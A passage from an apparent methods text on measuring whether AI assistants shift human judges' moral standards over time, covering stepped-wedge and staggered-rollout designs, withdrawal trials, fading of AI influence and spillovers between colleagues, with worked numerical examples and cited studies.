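Dose trials and encouragement trials both leave some judges with little or no AI help until the trial ends. A laboratory that has already decided to give every judge an assistant may not accept that, but it can still use a staggered start, in which each group of judges begins using AI on a randomly assigned date.

Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, because in a table of groups by month, the exposed cells form a staircase. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) reviewed 12 early examples and gave two reasons for choosing the design. Researchers may expect a treatment to do more good than harm, which would make withholding it unethical, or they may be unable to deliver it to everyone at once. The second reason applies to a laboratory that can train only a few hundred judges a month, but the first applies less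 well, because the trial is meant to find out whether the assistant does harm.

### Four groups and four start dates

Suppose the laboratory randomly splits its 1,200 judges into four groups of 300, which get the assistant at the start of months 1, 2, 3 and 4. All of them score the anchor cases before the trial and at the end of every month. Suppose also that AI use raises a judge's scores by 2 points a month. That is faster than any drift in the earlier examples, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Without chance error, the mean scores would be as follows, with months of AI use in brackets:

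| Group starting in | Before | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 52 | 55 (1) | 57 (2) | 62 (3) | 65 (4) |
| Month 2 | 52 | 53 (0) | 55 (1) | 60 (2) | 63 (3) |
| Month 3 | 52 | 53 (0) | 53 (0) | 58 (1) | 61 (2) |
| Month 4 | 52 | 53 (0) | 53 (0) | 56 (0) | 59 (1) |

Judges who haven't started exposure yet show how scores change without AI. Their mean score rises by 1 point in month 1, stays level in month 2 and rises by 3 points in month 3. The mean score of the group that starts in month 1 rises by 3 points that month, so AI accounts for 2 of those points.

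An analysis that ignores the calendar overstates the effect of exposure here. Scores average 59.5 after judges start exposure and 52.9 before, a difference of 6.6 points, but the true average effect across the exposed scores is 4.0. The rest is background change, because most exposed scores come from late in the trial and most unexposed scores from early on. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, report that a significant number of published trials fail to adjust for such trends.

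### Calendar time and exposure time

*Mixed effects approach to the analysis of the stepped wedge* (Nickless, Voysey and colleagues, 2018) defines two measures of time in a stepped-wedge trial. Calendar time is the time since the study began, and exposure time is the time since a site received the treatment. In the table, calendar time runs along the top and exposure time is the number in brackets.

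If all judges start using the AI on the same day, then on any later date they have all used it for the same length of time. A laboratory that sees the AI's effect grow between months 1 and 3 can't tell whether longer use caused the growth or whether something that happened in month 3, such as a news story about an AI's good advice, made judges trust the assistant more.

Different start dates help to separate these explanations. In month 3, AI has raised scores by 6 points in the group with three months of use, 4 in the group with two and 2 in the group with one. If the effect depended only on the calendar month, it would be the same in all three groups. Real data are noisier, and an effect can depend on both the calendar month and the length of use. *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) leaves open whether a stepped-wedge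 trial can then separate the two.

### How the usual regression goes wrong

The standard analysis, which Hussey and Hughes popularized in 2007, does adjust for the calendar:

score = group effect + month effect + θ × exposed + e

Here "exposed" is 1 for a group that has started and 0 for one that hasn't. The group effect accounts for lasting differences between groups, and the month effect accounts for background change. The model's weak point is using a single number, θ, for the effect of AI, because this assumes the whole effect arrives at once and then stays constant.

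In month 3, the month-1 group rises from 57 to 62 and the month-3 group from 53 to 58. Each gains 2 points from AI and 3 from background change, so comparing their gains gives an AI effect of zero instead of 2 points. The regression uses the month-1 group as a control because "exposed" doesn't change for that group during month 3. But AI is still raising the group's scores, and the regression treats that rise as background change. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) uses the term "forbidden comparison" for comparing a late starter with an early one that was already exposed throughout.

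In 2021 the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon worked out how much such comparisons affect the regression's estimate, θ. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that θ is a weighted average of simpler before-and-after comparisons between groups. In the four-group trial, comparisons with groups that haven't started average 2.8 points, comparisons with groups that have already started average −0.8, and each kind gets half the weight. The regression therefore estimates an effect of 1.0 point, although AI moved every judge who used it by at least 2 points.

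The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the weight that the regression puts on each length of exposure. For this trial, the weights are 1.0 for the effect after one month, 0.3 after two, −0.1 after three and −0.2 after four. Suppose AI had no effect for two months, then raised scores by 4 points in the third month and by another 4 in the fourth. The estimate would be −0.1 × 4 − 0.2 × 8 = −2.0 points, and the laboratory would wrongly conclude that AI makes judges stricter. A laboratory worried about value drift is looking for this kind of slow change.

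The problem disappears if the effect doesn't change over time, even if the effect differs between groups. But *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) warns that this assumption is often implausible, because it rules out effects that build up with use or depend on the date.

### Comparing only with judges who haven't started

The most direct remedy is to drop the forbidden comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each group in each month. The laboratory would take a group's change since its last measurement before starting, then subtract the change over the same months among judges who still haven't started:

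effect = change in the group − change among those not yet started

By month 3, the month-2 group has changed by 60 − 53 = 7 points. The month-4 group, the only one still waiting, has changed by 56 − 53 = 3 points, so the effect of two months of AI use is 4 points. The same steps give three estimates of 2 points after one month, a second estimate of 4 points after two months, and one estimate of 6 points after three months.

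The laboratory can then average these estimates to suit its question. Averaging by length of use shows whether drift builds up, and averaging by calendar month shows whether AI had more influence in some months than in others. Callaway and Sant'Anna also suggest averaging by start date. This matters most when people choose their own dates, because those who expect to benefit most may start first.

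If some groups never start, researchers can use them alone as the comparison or combine them with groups that haven't started yet. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes both options. A laboratory that randomizes the dates and waiting periods can safely combine both kinds of group, which gives it more judges to compare with.

### What random dates add

Callaway and Sant'Anna's method was built for settings where nobody randomized anything. It assumes only that the groups would have changed in parallel without the treatment. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, show that researchers who did randomize the dates can get more precise estimates from the same data. For two groups, their estimator is:

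effect = difference after the start − β × difference before the start

Setting β to 0 ignores the earlier scores, while setting it to 1 compares the groups' changes, as Callaway and Sant'Anna do. Because the start dates are random, any difference between the groups before exposure is due to chance, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed β. The best value depends on how well earlier scores predict later ones, and the laboratory can estimate it from the data.

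Suppose judges' scores have a standard deviation of 13 points and a correlation of 0.7 between the two measurements. With 300 judges in each group, the standard error of the effect is 1.06 points if β is 0 (ignoring the earlier scores), 0.82 if β is 1 (comparing changes) and 0.76 if β is 0.7. If the correlation were 0.4, comparing changes would give a standard error of 1.16, which is worse than ignoring the earlier scores.

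The gains can be much larger in trials with many groups and dates. Roth and Sant'Anna reanalysed a Chicago trial that trained police officers in procedural justice at random dates. The original study reported large falls in complaints and in the use of force, but its analysis contained a statistical error. A corrected analysis using Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator found no significant effect on complaints, but could not exclude a fall of up to 33% of the earlier average. Roth and Sant'Anna's estimator excluded any fall larger than 13%. Its standard errors were between 1.4 and 8.4 times smaller across the outcomes.

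Random start dates also allow a simple test of whether AI had any effect. The laboratory shuffles the dates among the judges thousands of times and recalculates the estimate each time. If AI had no effect on anyone, the real dates would be no more likely than the shuffled dates to produce a large estimate. An estimate from the real dates that is larger than nearly all the others is therefore evidence of an effect.

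### Models that let the effect grow

Medical statisticians usually keep the standard model and replace θ with a separate effect for each length of exposure:

score = group effect + month effect + δ(months of use) + e

In the example, this model recovers the true effects of 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. The same judges score cases repeatedly, so the laboratory should also add a term for each judge's usual severity, as *Analysis of Cohort Stepped Wedge Cluster‐Randomized Trials With Nonignorable Dropout* does for trials that follow the same people throughout.

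The laboratory still has to decide which effect to report. The average effect over one to four months of use is 5 points. The effect after four months is 8 points, but only one group reaches four months. *Sample Size Calculations for Stepped Wedge Designs* notes that this choice can strongly affect a trial's chance of detecting an effect, and describes a software package, swCRTdesign, that calculates that chance.

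A model that lets the effect vary with the wrong measure of time can be as bad as one that holds it constant. Lee and colleagues simulated trials in which the effect grew with length of exposure from 0 to 6 points and averaged 2.83. The constant-effect model and a model whose effect varied by calendar month both gave negative estimates on average. When the true effect varied by calendar month, the constant-effect model came fairly close to the average effect in most of their scenarios, while a model whose effect varied with length of exposure could be far off.

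Lee and colleagues also reanalysed a trial that removed weekend health services from 12 Australian hospital wards. The exposure model gave a considerably higher estimate of the effect on patients' length of stay than the other two models, and they could not say which curve was correct. The calendar model had much the best score on a common measure of fit, where lower is better, but it may have been fitted to less data. It can't estimate an effect in the last of the seven periods, and its score is about six-sevenths of the others'. Lee and colleagues recommend using prior knowledge to choose between calendar time and exposure time. For value drift, that would usually mean exposure time, unless the laboratory expects to change the assistant during the trial.

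A simpler safeguard is to leave out the group effects, which random assignment permits. The regression then compares groups only within the same month, so it never treats an exposed group's growing effect as background change. In the four-group trial, this raises the estimate from 1.0 to 3.0 points, which is still below the true average of 4.0 because the regression gives no weight to the last month. Leaving out the group effects also usually makes the estimate less precise.

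### When no one is left to compare with

In month 4, the judges' scores rose by 3 points in each of the four groups. AI added 2 points and the background change added 1, but nobody can tell this from the table because every group had started exposure by then. The scores would be the same if AI had added nothing and the background change had added all 3 points.

The exposure model can go past this point only by assuming that the first month of AI use has the same effect on the last group as on the earlier ones. In month 4, the month-1 group scores 6 points more than the month-4 group. If the month-4 group's first month of use added 2 points, as it did for the earlier groups, then four months of use must add 8. The laboratory could repeat this calculation for later months, but each estimate would depend on an earlier one and carry over its errors. All of these estimates would be wrong if the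 first month affected the last group differently.

This is a serious limitation for studying a lasting change in standards. A year-long trial in which everyone has started by month 4 has an unexposed comparison group for only the first three months. To measure the effect of a year's use directly, the laboratory must make some judges wait a year. It could start most of its judges in the first four months and hold back a random 200 until the end. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest adding a group that stays unexposed for the whole trial.

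### When judges know their date

All these methods assume that a future start date doesn't affect present verdicts. A judge who learns that the assistant will arrive in month 4 may try a chatbot at home in month 3 to prepare. If this raises the waiting group's scores by 1 point, a true effect of 2 points on the month-3 group will be estimated as 1. Judges who dread the change could give lower scores while they wait, which would make the estimate too high.

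If people are told their start dates a known time in advance, Roth and Sant'Anna suggest counting exposure from the announcement. But with a month's notice, the month-4 group would count as exposed in month 3, and the laboratory would lose its last comparison. It is better to tell judges only that everyone will get the assistant during the year, and to give each group its date a few days before it starts, after that month's measurement. An unusual rise in a group's use of outside AI tools just before it starts would suggest that its date had leaked.

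### When the assistant changes during the trial

Developers often replace their AI models within months, so a group that starts late may use a different one. Suppose the original assistant raises a judge's score by 2 points in the first month of use, and a new version released in month 3 raises it by 4. The groups that start in months 1 and 2 would then show a first-month effect of 2 points, and the group that starts in month 3 would show 4. The laboratory might wrongly conclude that the later judges were easier to influence. The early groups would also switch versions partway through, so a jump in their scores could look like a delayed effect of long use.

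The safest solution is to freeze the assistant. A laboratory that runs its own model can keep a copy of the weights, instructions, settings and any documents the assistant consults, and use them unchanged throughout the trial. A laboratory that rents a model should request a specific dated version instead of a name that always points to the latest one, and make sure the provider won't withdraw that version before the trial ends. Either laboratory should also stop the assistant from learning from judges' scores during the trial. Otherwise the early groups' scores would help shape the assistant that later groups use.

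Even a supposedly frozen system can change by mistake. The laboratory can send it the same hundred test cases every week and check whether its average verdict changes. The laboratory should also log the exact version and instructions that produced each piece of help a judge sees.

Freezing the assistant for a long trial means that, by the end, the result may apply to a version nobody uses any more. If an update can't wait, the laboratory can give the new version to a random half of the judges in each group, leave the old one with the rest, and compare the halves to measure the update's effect.

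### A rollout to customer-service agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a large staggered rollout of an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Their data covered 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. By the end of the study period, 1,636 agents had used the assistant. Most of these users started between the autumn of 2020 and the following winter.

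These dates were randomized only in a pilot with about 50 agents. Two employees of the AI firm ran all the training in small sessions, so only a few agents could start at a time, and managers decided who went when. Managers tried to avoid sending a whole team to training at once, which made some of the timing fairly arbitrary. But agents who eventually got the assistant were solving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it.

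After adjustment for differences between agents and for their time in the job, access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 0.30, or about 15%. The gain was 36% for the least skilled agents and zero for the most skilled, whose customers became slightly less satisfied. In the randomized trial at Alibaba, Ni and colleagues likewise found that the assistant made the lowest-rated agents respond faster and the highest-rated ones respond more slowly.

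Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with four methods that avoid forbidden comparisons, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's, and in most cases found larger effects. To reduce the influence of managers' choices, they also used the date when the first member of an agent's team got access as an instrument for the agent's own date. This raised the estimated gain from 0.30 to 0.55 problems solved per hour. The effect therefore seems reliably positive, but its size depends on which differences in timing the analysis uses.

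They also checked whether updates to the assistant had changed its effect. Because each update reached all users at once, they compared only each agent's first month with the assistant. Agents who started later, and so used a newer version, had similar first-month gains to those who started earlier. This is some evidence that the updates didn't change the effect on productivity, although smoother training for later groups could have hidden a difference between versions. Two versions that make people equally fast could also still differ in how much they change people's values.

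### Working through an outage

The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours, which let the researchers see what agents had learned. They compared how long chats took during large outages with how long the same agents' chats took before they had the assistant. Agents whose first outage came a month after they started were barely faster than before. After three months, they were clearly faster, even with the assistant down. When the assistant was working, chats became 10% to 15% shorter almost immediately and then stayed about the same.

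The gain during outages appeared among agents who had followed many of the assistant's suggestions from the start. Agents who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after long access. This suggests that agents learned by using the suggestions, though those who chose to follow them may also have been quicker learners.

The outage estimates are noisy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that outages were rare and not necessarily random. Some of the estimated gains during outages were larger than those with the assistant working, which suggests that the chats during outages differed somehow. An outage also didn't always affect everyone, so some of these chats may have had AI help. Only agents who started early could have had three months of exposure before an outage, so the apparent growth in gains with exposure may partly reflect differences between early and late starters.

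For judges, an anchor session with the assistant switched off is like a planned outage that affects everyone. The customer-service results make it plausible that months of AI use could change how people work without it. But shorter chats reflect knowledge and skill, and the longest outages lasted only hours, so these results can't show whether a change in standards would last through a longer period without AI.

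### Dates set by choices and events

Even with a better estimator, results can be biased if people choose their own start dates. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, and used projects that hadn't yet adopted it as controls, which avoids the forbidden comparisons. But a team might adopt the tool just as it begins a burst of work, and the burst would then look like an effect of the tool. Similarly, judges who could pick their own start dates might ask for an assistant when they were already warming to AI.

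Other studies use the date of an event. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, asked whether AI models and their users reinforce each other's beliefs. A model learns opinions from people and repeats them to other people, who take them as independent evidence. The next model learns from those people in turn, so everyone counts the same evidence more than once. In their mathematical model, one AI exchanges beliefs with many users about an unknown quantity. The group settles on a false answer if:

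number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough. This result depends on people never noticing that the AI is echoing them, and the model leaves out fact-checking and other independent sources that could correct the error.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages, and tested whether the trend in diversity bent downward when the site switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test.

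Other measures gave weaker results for one of the switches. Among the most active 1% of users, all six analyses pointed to lower diversity after switches, but only two were statistically significant. On the main measure, diversity fell over the year in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations.

Qiu and colleagues argue that most confounders change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend at a switch is some evidence of causation. But a new version can change what people use a chatbot for. If it is better at a popular task, more messages will be about that task, and diversity will fall even if nobody's beliefs have changed. Everyone using a given model on the site switched at the same time, so no group stayed on the old version for comparison. Users of the other model could serve as a rough comparison, but people could move between the two. The researchers describe their evidence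 as preliminary, say they aren't certain why diversity dropped, and call for randomized trials.

An AI company could run such a trial by moving randomly chosen groups of users to the new version a few weeks apart and comparing them with users still on the old one. To test for the feedback loop, the company would also need two versions that differed only in whether their training included recent data from users. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. A laboratory could stagger updates to its judges' assistant in the same way and use the anchor cases to tell whether the judges' verdicts had changed or only the questions they asked.

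## Taking AI away from judges who already use it

A staggered start requires judges who haven't yet used AI. If all 1,200 judges have already worked with an assistant for a year, the laboratory can no longer randomize when they begin, but it can randomize whether they stop and for how long. A withdrawal trial compares people who stop using AI for a while with people who keep using it.

### Breaks of different lengths

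The laboratory might randomly assign 400 judges to give up AI for one day, 400 for two weeks and 400 for six months. All of them score the anchor cases before the breaks begin, after two weeks, after six months, and a few months after the six-month group resumes using AI. The one-day group goes back to AI almost immediately, so its scores show what happens with continued use. At the two-week measurement, the other two groups have both gone without AI since the start, so the laboratory can compare 800 judges who stopped using it with 400 who kept using it.

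During a break, software blocks the assistant and other AI services on the judge's work computer. Judges must also agree not to use AI at home, because they might otherwise just switch to another device. The laboratory logs violations but, as in the other designs, keeps violators in their assigned groups.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 625 American ChatGPT users. Participants had held an account for at least a month and used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day.

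The one-day break made the two groups' experiences more alike, since everyone had agreed to abstain and had a break to complete. If the control group had carried on as usual, its members might have guessed more easily what the researchers expected, and people who dislike giving up AI might have dropped out of only the 14-day group. But the trial compares 14 days with one day, so it would underestimate the effect of a 14-day break if a single day already had some effect.

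A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome. It also checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes conversations on other devices. The researchers could learn that someone had used a different assistant on a phone only if the person admitted it. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group had complied fully, compared with 92% of the one-day group, who had to abstain for much less time.

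Dropout was uneven even though the break was short. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. This may be because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the control group could earn only $5.71. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for the uneven dropout.

Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group (p = 0.028). People in the 14-day group also reported more in-person contact with others, and some described asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations. But the 14-day group also reported using AI less than the control group then, so the lower loneliness could be a lasting effect of the break or an effect of continued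 lighter use. Usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use.

The effect was larger among people who had held their ChatGPT accounts for longer, but their usual daily time on ChatGPT made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. Nobody randomized account age, though, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

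The trial shows that researchers can get several hundred regular users to stop for two weeks, and that stopping can change how they feel. It measured loneliness, mood, well-being, social life and work, but not values, so it provides no evidence about whether stopping would change users' moral standards.

### Social media breaks and political attitudes

Trials of social media have measured outcomes closer to values. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the American presidential election. They paid 27% of each group $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and paid the rest, who served as the control group, $25 to do so for one week. The six-week Facebook group cut its daily use by about 83% relative to the control group. The researchers scaled up their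 estimates accordingly to get the complier effect of not using the platform at all.

Deactivation reduced political participation by 0.17 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.09 for Instagram, mainly because people posted about politics less and signed fewer online petitions. Their attitudes hardly changed. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction on issue polarization, the gap between the two parties' supporters on eight questions such as immigration and policing. Affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one, fell by 0.03 standard deviations, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers also found no effects on affective polarization in a December survey.

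If judges' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.04 standard deviations is 0.4 points. A trial with 1,200 judges could not rule out an effect that small.

An earlier trial found a larger effect. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow, 2020) reported that deactivating Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced issue polarization by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the difference between the trials may come from the choice of issues, or from the large amount of political information people got from other sources in 2020. The second explanation could also apply to judges. If AI is widely covered in the news during the trial, a judge who gives up the assistant may still hear many of the same arguments.

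People also replace what they give up. Those who left Facebook spent roughly 10 more minutes a day on Instagram and other social apps, while the control group spent 43 minutes a day on Facebook's app. The estimated effect of a break therefore includes the effect of whatever people do instead. A judge without an assistant might consult a colleague, reread the guidelines, or spend longer on each case, and the laboratory should record which.

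### Why stopping may not undo starting

Allcott and colleagues conclude from the near-zero effects that any contribution Facebook makes to polarization is either small or takes more than five weeks to accumulate. But Facebook may also have changed people's attitudes years earlier, in a way that a few weeks' absence could not reverse.

The same problem affects the laboratory's trial. Let Y(keep) be a judge's score at the end of the trial if the judge keeps the assistant, Y(stop) the score if the judge gives it up, and Y(never) the score if the judge had never used AI. Then:

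Y(keep) − Y(never) = (Y(keep) − Y(stop)) + (Y(stop) − Y(never))

The left side is the whole effect of AI on the judge. The first part on the right is the difference that the break makes, and a withdrawal trial estimates only this part. The second part is the effect that remains after the break. This part matters most for value drift because drift is by definition a lasting change, but nobody can estimate it from a trial in which every judge has used AI.

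Suppose the laboratory's assistant has had one of four effects. The table gives the number of points by which abstaining judges would score below judges who kept the assistant, without chance error:

| Effect of the assistant | After two weeks off | After six months off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Raised scores by 2 points permanently | 0 | 0 |
| Raised scores by 2 points, but half the effect fades every ten weeks without AI | 0.3 | 1.7 |
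| Raised scores permanently and still adds 0.2 points a month | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The first two rows are identical, so the trial will give the same result whether AI has never influenced the judges or has permanently loosened their standards and has no further effect. After two weeks, all four rows are too similar for a trial with 1,200 judges to distinguish.

In the last row, the abstaining judges haven't recovered at all. They score lower only because the other judges have kept drifting. A laboratory that saw this 1.2-point gap might wrongly conclude that a break restores old standards, when it only prevents further change.

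### A feed that changed opinions in one direction

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both starting and stopping use of an algorithmic feed in the same trial. In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which added other posts and changed the order. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

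Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their opinions on policy and current political news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching off the algorithmic feed for people who had already been using it had no significant effect on those opinions. A shortage of participants can't explain this, because the second group was about three times as large as the first.

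The likely reason is that the algorithm had a lasting effect on which accounts people followed. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had, so they continued to see posts from accounts the algorithm may have led them to. An assistant could similarly leave a judge with material such as a checklist it wrote or a set of example verdicts. Judges who keep this material during a break from the assistant still have some of its advice.

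Participants had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed in how easily a feed could influence them. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that personality differences could contribute to it.

### How fast an AI's influence fades

A break has to last long enough for a temporary influence to fade. There is no direct evidence on how long this takes after a year of judging with AI, but several studies have followed people after conversations with chatbots.

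In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they favoured good consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73, so roughly 60% to 75% remained. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have repeated answers they remembered. Teng and colleagues found no significant fading over two weeks in their Hong Kong study of moral ratings.

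The effects of political persuasion seem to keep fading for months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. If influence kept fading by 60% every month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but about 14% remained in the second study. The studies used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the influence fades within weeks and part lasts much longer.

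Given these figures, a two-week break looks too short. If judges lose at most 40% of a 2-point influence in two weeks, the break will lower their scores by at most 0.8 points. With 800 judges abstaining and 400 who keep using AI, the trial would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a drop of 0.8 points. A year of daily use may also leave a more durable influence than one conversation, which would make the drop smaller and harder to detect.

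### Lost practice and inherited errors

Judges' scores can also change during a break from AI because of skill or effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a dozen fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of the last problems and skipped 20%, while participants who never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%.

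The first experiment excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. This removed weak participants from the control group but kept weak participants whom the AI had helped. A second experiment corrected this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The control group also had a sidebar with solutions it had already seen, which disappeared when the assistant did, so both groups lost a resource.

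This matters for the laboratory even though everyone scores the anchor cases without AI. Judges on a long break have practiced working without AI for months, while the others lose it only for the session. If the second group overlooks more misconduct because of this, it will look more lenient. The versions of the anchor cases that state the facts are therefore useful here too.

People can also keep making an assistant's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify samples in a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI. When the help stopped, they went on making the AI's errors. They may have learned a wrong rule for classifying the samples, which would not be value drift. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that a warning reduced this carry-over. Telling judges that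 a break is meant to undo the assistant's influence could act as such a warning, so the laboratory should give all groups the same neutral explanation.

### Longer breaks, second breaks and new recruits

Six months without AI gives the laboratory a much better chance of detecting an influence that fades. In the third row of the table, the gap grows to 1.7 points, which a comparison of 400 judges with 400 others would detect about two-thirds of the time. To distinguish this case from the one in the fourth row, the laboratory can give the assistant back to these judges and keep measuring. If the influence is temporary, the judges who had a break should become more lenient again and catch up with the rest. If it is permanent and still growing at the same rate for everyone, the gap should stay at 1.2 points.

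As a further check, the laboratory could repeat the cycle, randomly giving half of its judges AI in the first and third quarters of a year and the other half in the second and fourth. A temporary influence would make each group's scores rise when it has AI and fall back when it doesn't, relative to the other group. A permanent influence would raise scores further in each period of use, with no fall in between. If AI had no influence, or had already had its full effect, neither pattern would appear.

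No length or number of breaks can separate those last two possibilities. To tell them apart, the laboratory needs people with little exposure to AI. It could hire new judges who rarely use it, randomly make some of them wait a year for the assistant, and later take it away from some of those who got it at once. Suppose the recruits who keep the assistant average 57, those who stop also average 57, and those still waiting average 55. The break has made no difference, but AI has raised scores by 2 points and the rise has lasted. This result would apply only to the recruits, because judges who have worked with AI for years might have changed more, or might have been different to begin with.

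### Who agrees to stop

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Allcott and colleagues invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate their accounts. Their final sample was more liberal and more engaged with civic content than Facebook users as a whole. They weighted the sample to correct for such differences, but they warn that their results apply directly only to people who would stop for the payment offered.

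The judges who depend most on the assistant may refuse any reasonable sum to take a break from it, and they may also be the ones it has influenced most. The laboratory could order everyone to stop using it at work for a while, but it would still need their cooperation at home.

A study can learn something about reluctant judges by randomizing the payment it offers for a break before it assigns the breaks. Suppose 30% of judges agree to a six-month break for $40 a week and 60% agree for $160, and the break lowers scores by an average of 0.5 points in the first group and 1.1 in the second. Half of the second group would have agreed for $40. If the size of the payment doesn't affect verdicts, the average drop among the judges who needed the larger sum must be (1.1 − 0.5 × 0.5)/0.5 = 1.7 points. The effect on the 40% who would refuse either offer remains unknown, but the rise from 0.5 to 1.7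 suggests that it could be even larger.

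## When unexposed judges are influenced too

All of these designs compare judges with more exposure to AI to judges with less, and they assume that giving AI to one judge doesn't change the others' verdicts. That assumption is doubtful in a real office, where a judge without an AI assistant might eat lunch with colleagues who have one and hear them explain why deleting a file hardly matters if the user can restore it. The same judge also reads emails and news articles written with AI, and lives in a society whose attitudes AI may be changing.

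A spillover is an effect of one person's AI exposure on another person's verdicts. If exposed judges persuade their unexposed colleagues to adopt their new standards, the two groups become more alike and a trial underestimates the effect of AI. If the unexposed judges dislike their colleagues' leniency and become stricter in response, the trial overestimates it. In a staggered start, the bias can also change from month to month, because the judges still waiting for an AI assistant have more and more colleagues who already use one.

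Influence that reaches everyone equally is harder to notice, because it cancels out along with background change when exposed judges are compared with unexposed ones. If a laboratory finds an AI effect of 2 points and background change of 3 points, AI may still have caused some of those 3 points by changing society.

### Randomizing teams, then judges

The laboratory can measure spillovers between colleagues by randomizing twice. Suppose its 1,200 judges work in 60 teams of 20 that have little contact with each other. The laboratory first picks 30 teams at random, then randomly picks 16 of the 20 judges (80%) in each of those teams to get the assistant. No one in the other 30 teams gets it. Hudgens and Halloran showed in 2008 which effects this two-stage randomization can identify. In *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2017), Baird, Bohren and colleagues worked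 out how to choose the shares.

A year later, unexposed judges in untouched teams have drifted by an average of 1.6 points. In the other teams, unexposed judges have drifted by 2.8 points and exposed judges by 6.8. The laboratory can now calculate three effects:

direct effect = 6.8 − 2.8 = 4.0 points

spillover effect = 2.8 − 1.6 = 1.2 points

total effect = 6.8 − 1.6 = 5.2 points

In a team where 80% of judges have the assistant, the direct effect is the difference between having it and not having it. The spillover effect is the influence of exposed colleagues on a judge without the assistant. The total effect is the difference between an exposed judge and a judge in a team with no AI.

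To predict how much a whole team's average will change, the laboratory weights each effect by the share of judges who experience it: 0.8 × 5.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 4.4 points. Hudgens and Halloran call this the overall effect, but Baird and colleagues call it the "Total Causal Effect", so readers may need to check what a paper means by "total".

Suppose the laboratory had run an ordinary trial within a single team, again with 80% of the judges exposed. It would have observed only the 6.8-point change in exposed judges and the 2.8-point change in unexposed ones. It would have correctly estimated the direct effect as 4.0 points, but it would have estimated background change as 2.8 points instead of 1.6. The 1.2-point difference is an effect of AI that the laboratory would have mistaken for background change.

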